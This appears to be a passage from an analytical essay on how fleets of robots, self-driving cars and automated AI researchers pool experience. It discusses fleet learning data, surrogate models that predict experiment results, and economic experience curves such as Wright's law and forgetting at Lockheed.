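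The largest of these experiments, in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), used 96 two-armed robots. In one day, they made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes. After each attempt, people reset the table and recorded whether the robot had succeeded, but they did not correct the robots' movements. The robots ran for a total of 660 hours, which would have taken one robot 96 days at the same number of hours per day.

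The method uses failed attempts to decide which parts of successful ones to emphasize in training. After a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of video from just before the end of the attempt and looks for similar moments in the successful attempts of every robot in the fleet. It then trains the shared policy more often on what the successful robots did at those moments, including about a second before and after.

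The policy succeeded 79.2% of the time before this training, thanks to earlier human demonstrations and corrections. Training with eight robots made it worse, but training with 16 raised the rate to 86.7%, and training with 96 raised it to 98.3%. Each rate comes from 120 trials on two robots that took no part in the training, so the gain with 16 robots could be chance, but the gain with 96 is much too large for that. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so the larger fleets also had more data. The experiment can't show whether 16 robots would have done as well as 96 if they had practised for six days.

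Pooling alone did not help. When the team switched off the search for similar moments and trained on all the successes equally, 16 robots reached 64.2%, well below the starting policy.

The robots also worked at very different speeds. A typical attempt took 3.2 minutes, but some robots completed 45 attempts that day and others 222. When the team replayed the day's records as if every robot had to wait for the slowest robot before the next round, the fleet completed 33% as many attempts. Some of that loss came from faults and long pauses, but even with every pause set to its robot's typical length, waiting for the slowest robot cut the total to 78%.

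### How an event on the road reaches other cars

A car's cameras record far more than the car can upload, so software in the car selects what to keep. Tesla engineers write rules called triggers, which might fire when the driver brakes hard or takes over, or when two parts of the software give conflicting results about what is ahead. Engineers can also run a new model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions without controlling the car, and collect the moments when it gets something wrong. The car then uploads a short clip.

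People or larger models label the clips, and engineers add them to the training data and retrain the central model. They test the new version on recorded cases, in simulation and on test cars before sending it to customers in stages. Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, said in a 2021 talk that his team had written 221 triggers and gone through seven rounds of shadow mode to train a system that judged distance and speed from cameras alone. In July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI software at Tesla, said that the company extracts unusual cases from the fleet's driving and feeds them back into the model, according to *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*, an article by Basenor, a seller of Tesla accessories.

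The whole cycle takes much longer for cars than for laboratory robots. Versions 12, 13 and 14 of Tesla's driving software reached customers in early 2024, December 2024 and October 2025, with smaller updates every few weeks in between. Much of the delay is probably due to testing, since a bad update to a car's software could kill someone, while a bad phone-packing policy only wastes some attempts.

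### Miles driven and miles needed

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and said in an earlier update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Tesla's total is much larger, but its customers still have to supervise the car. Carscoops reported in May 2026 that the count on Tesla's safety page had passed 10 billion supervised miles, driven by more than a million cars. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles* (2026) gives a total of 14 billion by late August. The fleet was averaging more than 20 million miles a day at the start of the year, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

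Tesla therefore has roughly 50 times as many miles as Waymo, yet Waymo is the one carrying passengers without a driver on a large scale. Electrek notes that Elon Musk once said 6 billion miles would be enough and later raised the figure to 10 billion. It also reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, which it estimates is four times the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. The comparison shows that total miles are a poor guide to how much a fleet has learned, but it can't show what a mile of data is worth, because the two companies use different sensors, maps and methods.

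Developers also need miles to prove that a car is safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how many in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives m miles without a death, it can claim with 95% confidence to be at least as safe as that once

m = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

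A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover about 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars 400 years.

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers 275 million miles in 16 months, but would need 42 years to cover 8.8 billion. Measuring how often more common events happen takes far fewer miles. Waymo estimates that through June 2026 its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026, enough for a fairly precise comparison if Waymo's estimate for human drivers is right.

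### An event that occurs once in ten million miles

Suppose a certain event, such as a mattress falling off the lorry ahead at night, occurs on average once in ten million miles. If encounters are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in m miles is

1 − e^(−m / 10,000,000)

If an event happens on average once every 10 million miles, a car that covers 12,000 miles a year for 15 years has a 1.8% chance of encountering it, while a fleet has a 95% chance after a combined 30 million miles.

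| Who is driving | Distance | Average wait for one event | Time to collect 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car | 12,000 miles a year | 830 years | 83,000 years |
| A fleet of Waymo's size | 4 million miles a week | 2.5 weeks | 4.8 years |
| A fleet of Tesla's size | 20 million miles a day | Half a day | 50 days |

Gathering experience of unusual road events is an ideal case for parallel work. Each car can encounter a falling mattress without waiting for another car's results, so doubling the fleet halves the average time until one of them does.

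The cars also have to detect the event. If a trigger for falling objects goes off by mistake once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 20 million miles a day uploads 20,000 false alarms a day along with about two real cases. Someone has to sort these uploads or train a model to do it. In a supervised car, the driver may also take over before the software reacts, so the data won't show what it would have done.

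### Why most miles teach little

Once a model can handle the common situations, another mile on a quiet motorway adds almost nothing. The table shows how quickly the returns fall. It gives the number of kinds of unusual event that a fleet meets for the first time in a million miles of driving. It assumes 50 kinds, in five groups of ten. Each kind in the first group occurs once in 10,000 miles, and each later group is ten times rarer, down to once in 100 million miles.

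| Miles already driven | New kinds of event in the next million miles |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 1 million | 3.3 |
| 10 million | 0.44 |
| 100 million | 0.04 |

By the last row, the fleet drives about 27 million miles for each new kind of event. The kinds it hasn't encountered may still be worth finding, because some could be deadly.

This is why developers select their data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models at Waymo to predict how cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move over the next 11 seconds. They used 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, after removing duplicates and filtering for interesting and varied scenes. Waymo's fleet now drives that distance in about ten days.

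They trained 84 models with different amounts of computing power, C, and found that the lowest achievable loss followed

L = a × C^b + L∞

where b is negative and L∞ is a floor that more computing would not lower. For ten times the computing power, the best choice was a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many training examples. The floor may reflect real unpredictability in traffic, but Baniodeh and colleagues say it could also come from the limited size of the dataset, repeated passes over the same data or overlap between examples. Since they increased model size and data together, their curve doesn't show what extra miles alone would add.

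Variety also matters in robot data. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours, but was 82% with 160 hours. More expert demonstrations didn't help because the remaining failures began in positions that the robot got into and the experts didn't.

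Extra data keeps helping for longer when the collection is broader. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) tested robots on a wide range of skills in unfamiliar conditions. Success rose from 17.1% with 300 hours of training data to 22.6% with 1,200, 27.3% with 5,000 and 44.1% with 30,000. There was no sign of a ceiling, but the gain per thousand extra hours fell from about 6 percentage points to 0.7. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports steady improvement from 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot. Some developers now gather this data without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) uses more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers.

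### What simulation adds

A simulator lets a developer get many results from one rare event. The developer can recreate the scene with the falling mattress and vary the car's speed, the distance to the lorry and the position of the car in the next lane. With ten values of each, one recording becomes 1,000 test cases. These can all run at once, and nobody gets hurt if the software fails.

It also shows what would have happened if the car had acted differently. In Baniodeh and colleagues' tests, the model drove through 30-second scenes and chose a new action ten times a second. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while learned models controlled the rest so that they could react. The car failed a scene if it caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as the developers used more computing power, in much the same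 way as the loss did. Models that scored better on recorded driving therefore also drove better in the simulator, a link that earlier studies had often failed to find.

Simulated road users are a weak point. A cyclist replayed from a recording won't swerve when the car does something new, and one that reacts is only as realistic as the model behind it. Developers also need real-world driving to discover kinds of event nobody thought to simulate.

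### How research differs from packing phones

A fleet of robots or cars that pool their experience can get years' worth of one machine's practice in a day. How well this works for research depends on what the trials have in common.

| Feature | Packing a phone | Driving | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a trial | About 3 minutes | Seconds for one event | Minutes to weeks |
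| Similarity of trials | Same task, same type of robot | Same task, different roads | Often a different question each time |
| What determines the next trial | Someone resets the table | Traffic | Often the last result |
| How the fleet shares what it learns | New weights during the session | New weights after weeks or months | Mostly logs and checkpoints |

The 96 robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, while the four agents in the Athanor campaign got 255 full evaluations in 104 hours, or about one every 24 minutes. A failed packing attempt takes a robot a few minutes, but a failed run of the kind in *Elastic Horizon* would occupy eight processors for 85 hours.

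Similar trials are easier to pool. Each successful attempt at packing a phone is a direct example of what the policy should do, and the software can train on it without an explanation of why it worked. But a result about the right share of Zulu text helps the next project only if a researcher can draw a general lesson from it.

Robots depend partly on earlier results, because a policy has to improve before it can make the mistakes that come next. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, 16 robots reached 86.7% when they received a new policy every 500 training steps, but only 80.0% when they received one every 1,500. However, each round is short, and nobody has to think of a new task in between. Robots need only the latest weights to start the next attempt, while a researcher may need to understand the last result first.

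Fleets of machines also get some variety without anyone planning it. Levine and colleagues' robot arms had different camera angles and unevenly worn grippers, and cars meet different weather and roads. With copies of a language model, someone has to add the variety deliberately.

Research probably resembles driving most in its rare technical failures. If a fault in the hardware or the training software ruins one run in 10,000, an agent that does 56 runs a month, like the one in the Dublin study, would encounter it about once in 15 years. A thousand copies running ten-hour experiments would encounter it seven times a month and could warn each other through a log. The same is true of crashes, bad data files and anything else that turns up by chance in ordinary work. It is less true of discoveries, which usually require someone to choose the right experiment.

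The robots also learned something different from what a researcher has to learn. They got better at a task that researchers had chosen, using a method that the researchers had designed. For the researchers, a day with 96 robots and 9,834 attempts produced one result, a success rate of 98.3%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, they compared at least seven versions on 16 robots each and got one success rate per version, with a margin of error of six to nine percentage points. The 96 robots could have trained six of those versions at once, but the researchers would still have had to wait for the results before designing a better method. An automated researcher would be in the same position as these researchers.

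## Predicting results instead of running experiments

A researcher who can predict a result well enough doesn't have to wait for it. A surrogate is a model that predicts an experiment's result without running the experiment in full. It can be as simple as a curve fitted to a few data points or as complicated as a language model that reads the experiment's code.

| Kind of surrogate | What it uses | What it predicts |
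|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | The first part of a training run | The score at the end of that run |
| Scaling law | Several small runs of one recipe | The loss of a larger run of the same recipe |
| Tabular or learned benchmark | Thousands of finished runs from one set of designs | The score of any design in the set |
| Language model | Descriptions or code, sometimes with past results | Which of two ideas will do better, or by how much |

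### Stopping weak runs early

Loss usually falls quickly at the start of a training run and slowly later. Software can fit a curve to the losses so far, extend it to the planned end of the run and estimate the chance that the run will beat the best result to date. If that chance is very low, the software stops the run and frees the GPU.

Successive halving is a simpler method that only compares runs with each other. It trains every candidate briefly, keeps the best ones, trains those for longer and repeats. Researchers often keep a third of the candidates at each stage rather than half. Suppose there are 81 candidates and a full run takes ten hours. The table shows training time in units of 1/81 of a full run, or about 7.4 minutes.

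| Stage | Candidates | Total training per candidate (units) | Compute for the stage (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 54 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 54 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 54 |

The stages add up to 297 units if each survivor resumes from its checkpoint. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561 units, so the method saves about 95% of the compute. On one GPU, the search takes 37 hours instead of 810.

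With 81 GPUs it saves no time, because the winner still has to train for ten hours and all 81 full runs would have finished by then. A large fleet gains spare GPUs instead, enough to test about 22 times as many candidates for the same compute.

The method can also drop the best candidate. If that candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each of the four cuts, it has only a 66% chance of winning. The risk is highest for candidates that improve slowly at first, such as large models, models with a low learning rate or the half-trained model that Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe.

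### Predicting a large run from small ones

To fit a scaling law, researchers train the same recipe at several sizes and find the curve that best matches the results. The curve often has a floor that the loss approaches as compute grows, like the one Baniodeh and colleagues fitted for driving models. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 4.0, 3.4 and 3.0. The curve through these points has a floor of 2.2. The losses are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8 above that floor, so the gap shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in compute. Two more tenfold increases would lower the loss to about 2.56. OpenAI used a formula of this kind to predict GPT-4's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

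Small errors grow when researchers extrapolate this far. If noise had raised the third loss from 3.00 to 3.02, the prediction for 10,000 units would have risen by 0.07. The curve also applies only to the recipe that produced it, so a new recipe may need its own set of small runs.

Scaling laws work best for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict general text and one loss measures its progress throughout. Zhou and colleagues say that post-training, which turns such a model into an assistant, has no measure that predicts the final result with little compute. The stages of post-training minimise different losses on different scales, so researchers can't rank recipes by a common loss. Even in pretraining, models with similar losses can perform differently on practical tests. Researchers therefore have to train and evaluate a model to find out how good a post-training recipe is.

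### Benchmarks that cover a whole set of designs

Some researchers run all the experiments in advance. NAS-Bench-101 trained about 423,000 small image classifiers and stored the results in a table. Anyone testing a search method can look up a design's accuracy instead of training the classifier.

A table of results is impossible when there are too many designs to train each one. NAS-Bench-301 covers about 10^18 designs, so it trained roughly 60,000 of them on CIFAR-10 and fitted models that predict accuracy from a graph of the design. It then checked the predictions on designs left out of the fitting. The resulting surrogate model predicts accuracy almost immediately for any design in the set, but the set includes only one family of image classifiers.

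*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It describes a small language model trained on public training logs to predict a run's final performance and loss curve from its full list of settings. The logs cover models of up to 430 million weights and only two choices of training data. The largest models in the test had 1.2 billion weights. The paper calls the work a proof of concept.

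### Predicting which idea will win

The surrogates described so far need numerical results from closely related runs. A language model can compare ideas that nobody has tried by drawing on text about similar ones.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from conference papers. They extracted pairs of competing methods, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, and removed the results from the descriptions. The winner was the method that did better on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it an agent that searched for related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

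The system was right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. Wen and colleagues asked about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Under this rule, making one random guess per pair would score 50%, and making a separate random guess for each order would score 25%. The 52% may therefore slightly understate the untrained model's ability to predict results.

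Twenty-five specialists in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs. Five of them judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, and the system was right 64.4% of the time. Counting only the best specialist on each topic, picked after the results were known, raised the human accuracy to 60.0%. With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%, so the test is weak evidence that the system beats good researchers.

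Another test used 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea and its baseline. The system got 21 right (63.6%), which could be luck. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea, so even a modest predictor could save a lot of work.

A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

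### Predicting how a program will score

An automated researcher usually has to choose between programs. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that agents had written for 26 Kaggle competitions and formed 18,438 pairs. Language models read both programs in a pair and a report describing the data, then predicted which program would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time.

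Even when Zheng and colleagues ran the programs and compared their scores on held-back training data, they picked the better one only 72.2% of the time. The model's predictions, which took seconds, therefore provided about half the improvement over chance that hours of running provided. But the model was poor at choosing from longer lists, finding the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

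Newer models can also estimate how much a change will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose and make changes to programs for eight Kaggle tasks, then asked five models to predict the new scores. Over 269 changes, the best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, explained 49% of the variation (R² = 0.49) and got the direction right 82% of the time. GPT-6 Astra explained 38%. Half of the proposals were deliberate attempts to lower the score, which probably made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research.

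Bansal and colleagues estimate that if predictions and results follow a bell curve, choosing the change with the highest predicted result achieves about √R² of the best available gain, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. Prediction accuracy varied a lot by task, with an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

All five models also underestimated the effects of large changes. When a change improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. This is partly sensible, since cautious guesses are best when information is poor. However, the reported figures imply that changes Opus 5.5 expected to gain 1 standard deviation gained only about 0.8 on average, so a researcher who picks the changes with the highest predictions should expect slightly smaller gains than predicted.

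### Using predictions in a real search

Zheng and colleagues tested whether their predictor speeds up research, which neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues did. At each improvement step, their agent, ForeAgent, wrote ten candidate programs and used predictions to choose one to run. They compared it with AIDE, an agent that runs every program it writes, on five scientific tasks with a 12-hour limit. ForeAgent converged about six times as fast, explored 3.2 times as many programs, and beat 6% more of the human competitors. The test was small, with three runs on each task, but two of the five tasks were not among the 26 competitions.

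In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate model on 497,056 past runs of agents' programs. It predicts everything a program would print, including error messages and the final score. On new programs for the same 17 tasks, its output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the better of two larger models without this training.

Ko and colleagues' agent wrote four candidate programs per step and used the predictions to choose or combine them. The software then ran the chosen program if the surrogate's prediction was uncertain or if the predicted score would be a new record. Otherwise it continued from the prediction alone. Ko and colleagues tried five selection methods. All five beat AIDE on average, scoring between 48 and 55 against AIDE's 45 on a measure of human competitors beaten, though several of these gains are small enough to be noise.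 The saving in execution time is clearer. AIDE spent 9.9 of its 12 hours running programs, while the guided agents spent between 4.8 and 6.2 hours.

Half a million runs is a lot to collect before predictions can replace any experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, needed far fewer because they gave a general model the records to read instead of training it on them. They used 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours in total, or about 65 GPU-hours each. Without any records, Claude Opus 5's predicted ranking of new experiments had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true ranking. With records from the same research setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

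Records from other settings also helped, though less. Across five pretraining set-ups, they raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. Wang and colleagues then ran searches of eight rounds each. In every round, the model received 16 new candidates and chose three to test. Starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The candidates did not depend on earlier results, so these searches measured how well the model chose experiments but not how well it could think of new ones.

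Their results also qualify Zhou and colleagues' point about post-training. With records, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.70 for teaching a model mathematics and from 0.48 to 0.62 for using reinforcement learning to train one to write code. A model can therefore partly predict post-training results after seeing others from the same setting. But producing those other results takes a lot of compute, since the coding experiments took about 400 GPU-hours each.

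### Screening a thousand ideas

Suppose 5% of a fleet's ideas would succeed, and a predictor passes 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 ideas, 50 are good and 950 are bad. The predictor passes 40 good ideas and 190 bad ones, so 40 of the 230 that pass, or about 17%, will succeed. Each real run is then about 3.5 times as likely to succeed. An agent that runs 72 experiments a month would find about 12.5 good ideas instead of 3.6, but it would need more than 300 ideas to fill those runs.

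Each run also yields more information, about 0.67 bits on average instead of 0.29.

That predictor is better than the ones above. If its scores follow a bell curve for both good and bad ideas, it would rank a good idea above a bad one about 88% of the time. The table shows what less accurate predictors would achieve under the same assumption.

| Accuracy on a mixed pair | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Share of passed ideas that succeed | Successes per run, compared with no screening |
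|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 58% | 42% | 7% | 1.4 times |
| 77% | 70% | 30% | 11% | 2.2 times |
| 88% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 3.5 times |

The first two accuracies come from Zheng and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues. The comparison is rough because their pairs did not consist of one successful idea and one failure.

A fleet with plenty of ideas can use a higher cut-off. The 88% predictor might then pass only 4% of the bad ideas and 47% of the good ones, and about 38% of those that pass would succeed. The fleet would lose more than half of its good ideas, which is acceptable if it can easily produce more of equal value, but a serious loss if some of the rejected ideas have no substitute.

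### Unfamiliar ideas and hard searches

Surrogates learn from past results, so they tend to be least accurate on unfamiliar ideas. Mule and colleagues' model's accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7% on ideas from outside language processing, where random guessing would score 25%. On three tasks that Ko and colleagues left out of training, their surrogate matched the real output 53.3% of the time instead of 77.9%.

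Wang and colleagues give an example of how old results can mislead. Variants of an optimizer called Muon had improved most of the models in the researchers' records, so a simple method that averages similar cases predicted that one variant would help another model too. But that model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without the records, because it could take into account the optimizer that the other model already used.

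A surrogate's errors do more damage when it is used to rank more candidates. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a feature that makes the surrogate wildly overestimate its score. A researcher who compares ten candidates has a 1% chance of including an overestimated one, which would then rank first. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%. ForeAgent compared ten candidates at a time and Ko and colleagues' agent compared four, so their results can't show how well prediction would work for a fleet that ranks thousands.

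A fleet can guard against this by running the actual experiments for the predicted winners, as Ko and colleagues do with every predicted record. Each failure exposes an error in the surrogate, and the fleet can add the result to the surrogate's training data. This takes one run per false winner, which is manageable if the surrogate makes few kinds of error. If it makes many, the fleet may use most of its runs to correct the surrogate.

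A fleet may also end up testing only familiar ideas, even without a surrogate. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model learned to propose ideas through reinforcement learning on the scores of real runs. Its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple ones. A surrogate that undervalues unusual ideas would probably make this worse.

One remedy is to favour candidates for which the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. Ko and colleagues added a bonus for uncertainty when choosing among improvements, and their agent's average score was 45.4 with the bonus and 38.6 without it. A surrogate used this way helps to choose the most useful real experiment. The method depends on accurate estimates of uncertainty, and a model can make confident but wrong predictions about candidates unlike those in its training data.

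### Saving experiments and gaining experience

A correct prediction can make an experiment unnecessary, but it doesn't add an observation. If a surrogate model learns from 500 real results and then predicts 10,000 more, the AI researchers still have only 500 observations. Copies that use the same surrogate also share its mistakes, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

A surrogate can still pass on experience that the fleet already has. No single copy could have run the 2,653 experiments in Wang and colleagues' records within a reasonable time, but a copy can read hundreds of them before making a choice. In one pretraining set-up, letting Claude Opus 5 reason for as long as possible raised the correlation between its predictions and the true ranking only from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it past records at the lowest reasoning setting raised the correlation to 0.89. This fits Sourbut's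 view that deliberation is a poor substitute for observations.

Screening also affects what the fleet can learn later. In the example with 1,000 ideas, the surrogate rejects 770, and 10 of those are good. If nobody runs any of the rejected ideas, the researchers can't find out which ones it got wrong, and the surrogate can't be trained on those mistakes. Running 100 of them at random would turn up only one or two good ideas on average, so a laboratory that judged each run by its immediate gain would never do it. But those runs would show where the surrogate's predictions fail, which researchers need to know if they rely on it.

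Surrogates might also let a copy practise choosing experiments without waiting for results. If the copy takes a minute to choose each design and NAS-Bench-301 predicts the result immediately, the copy can complete 1,500 rounds in 25 hours, as many as the human researcher in the earlier example completes in thirty years. It would learn how to search that set of image classifiers, but it would also learn any errors in the surrogate. Researchers would have to test it on real experiments of a different kind to find out whether the practice had improved its research taste more generally.

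## Experience curves and the value of further experiments

A fleet gains experience from each real result, but it probably learns less from the ten-thousandth than from the tenth. Economists have measured how the value of experience declines in factories by fitting experience curves, which relate the cost of making a unit to the number of units the producer has made so far.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, published evidence that planes get cheaper to build as a factory makes more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe the rule now called Wright's law, in which the cost of a given model falls as a power of the number produced:

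cost = a × x^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first plane, x is the number built so far and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Every doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). According to *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a 20% fall per doubling as standard. This is an 80% curve, with b about 0.32.

Going from 10,000 units to 10 million takes just under ten doublings. Each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so the cost falls to about 11% of what it was (0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.11). The first doubling takes 10,000 extra units and saves 20% of the starting cost, while the last takes about 5 million extra units and saves less than 3% of it.

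*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* reports that Wright's own claim was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far. If that average follows an 80% curve, the latest plane costs about 1 − b, or 68%, of the average. The curves for the two costs have nearly the same slope, but anyone comparing fitted curves has to check which cost each one describes.

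Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve and offered three explanations for it. Kenneth Arrow made learning central in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He argued that people learn by trying to solve problems that come up in their work, and that repeating the same problem soon teaches them very little, so steady learning needs a steady supply of new problems. Arrow measured experience by cumulative investment in machines because each new machine changes the problems workers face.

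### What a unit of research would be

Applying Wright's law to research requires choosing a unit and a measure of cost. A natural choice is to count results as units and use GPU-hours per useful finding as the cost. Rounds of experiments are also a plausible unit, and the choice between results and rounds makes a very large difference for a fleet.

The human career in the earlier example produced 15,000 results in 1,500 rounds. A thousand copies that start with that much experience and run ten-hour experiments would add 72,000 results each month, but only 72 rounds. The table gives their cost per useful finding as a share of the starting cost, assuming an 80% curve.

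| Time | If results are the unit | If rounds are the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 57% | 98% |
| 1 year | 27% | 86% |
| 5 years | 16% | 65% |

If experience is measured in rounds, a lone agent would also get to 86% after a year, so the other 999 copies would have added nothing to its skill. If experience is measured in results, the lone agent would only get to 98%.

The cost is hard to define too. An aircraft factory can compare the cost of its hundredth plane with that of its tenth, but a laboratory doesn't make the same finding twice. Easy findings tend to come first, so the cost per finding can rise even as the researcher improves. The agent in the Dublin study needed more ideas for each success late in the project, when it had more experience but was working on harder images and improving a design that was already good.

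A fairer measure would use new problems of equal difficulty, like the tasks in TasteVal. If an inexperienced system needs 40 GPU-hours to reach the expert's score on such problems, an 80% curve predicts 32 GPU-hours after its experience doubles and a little over four after ten doublings.

### Forgetting at Lockheed

Benkard had unusually detailed records for the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984, with the labour hours for each of the 250 planes. Over the first 112 planes, labour hours per plane followed an ordinary experience curve and fell to about a sixth of the first plane's. They then rose, and planes built years later took more hours than the 112th, although Lockheed had built many more planes by then.

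Benkard tested several explanations, including a strike in 1977, the changing rate of production and the cost of taking on staff. None of them accounted for the rise. A model in which experience decays did much better:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes finished last month

If δ = 1, Lockheed keeps everything it has learned, and the formula reduces to Wright's. Allowing δ to be below 1 cut the unexplained variation by more than three quarters. Benkard's main estimate of δ was 0.96, so about 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year was left at the end.

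He thinks this happened because most of the experience was in the workforce. Production ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year, so Lockheed repeatedly laid people off and later hired others. Its union contract also let senior workers move into other jobs when posts opened or closed, and one opening could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Some tasks came up so rarely that workers may have forgotten how to do them.

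Lockheed lost more of its experience when it introduced a new version of the plane, the L-1011-500. The new version had a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, and Lockheed built it in the same plants as the older versions, but Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the production tasks overlapped. He considers this an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

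Other economists doubt that forgetting is so important. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly, though Benkard estimated that firms retain much more of it. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the archives on American wartime shipyards, the best-known case of rapid forgetting. With better data and controls for the mix of ships, he found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, and possibly none.

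The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a dispute about forgetting in aircraft production. The economists Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had worked on the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, compared costs before and after strikes. During a strike, the regular workers get out of practice while supervisors and managers replace them on the line. If the managers still know how to build the plane, higher costs afterwards may come from disruption rather than lost knowledge.

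### Where a factory keeps its knowledge

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a car assembly plant, including data on hundreds of separate processes. They found that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. They say this fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. For example, a worker who notices that a door won't close properly can report it. Once an engineer has changed the tool used to fit the doors, the next worker can fit them correctly without knowing why the tool changed.

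In a fleet of AI researchers, one copy's context corresponds to the worker's memory, and a shared log, an improved training program or new weights correspond to the changed tool. Copies don't resign, so turnover like Lockheed's is not a problem, but clearing a copy's context can similarly lose unrecorded experience.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) found that the experience curve in chip making came from deliberate work to raise yields, the share of chips that function, and not simply from producing more chips. It also found that firms lose some knowledge when they transfer a new process, because that knowledge applies only where engineers developed the process. Similarly, a fleet of AI researchers that ran a million experiments without investigating why any of them failed would match an experienced researcher's output but learn much less.

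### Learning from other chip makers

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much firms learn from each other, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms for seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, but this can fall below 10% with experience. Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, the same as Wright's figure.

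They modelled a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The fraction averaged 0.28 for firms in the same country and 0.32 for firms abroad, so a chip made by another firm, at home or abroad, added about a third as much experience as one of the firm's own. But the rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any one firm, so a firm usually got more of its experience from others' production than from its own.

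Irwin and Klenow had no data on each firm's costs, so their estimates depend on the assumptions they used to infer costs from prices and market shares. They also couldn't tell how knowledge passed between firms. Firms in a joint venture didn't seem to learn more from each other than unconnected firms did, though the data on this were imprecise.

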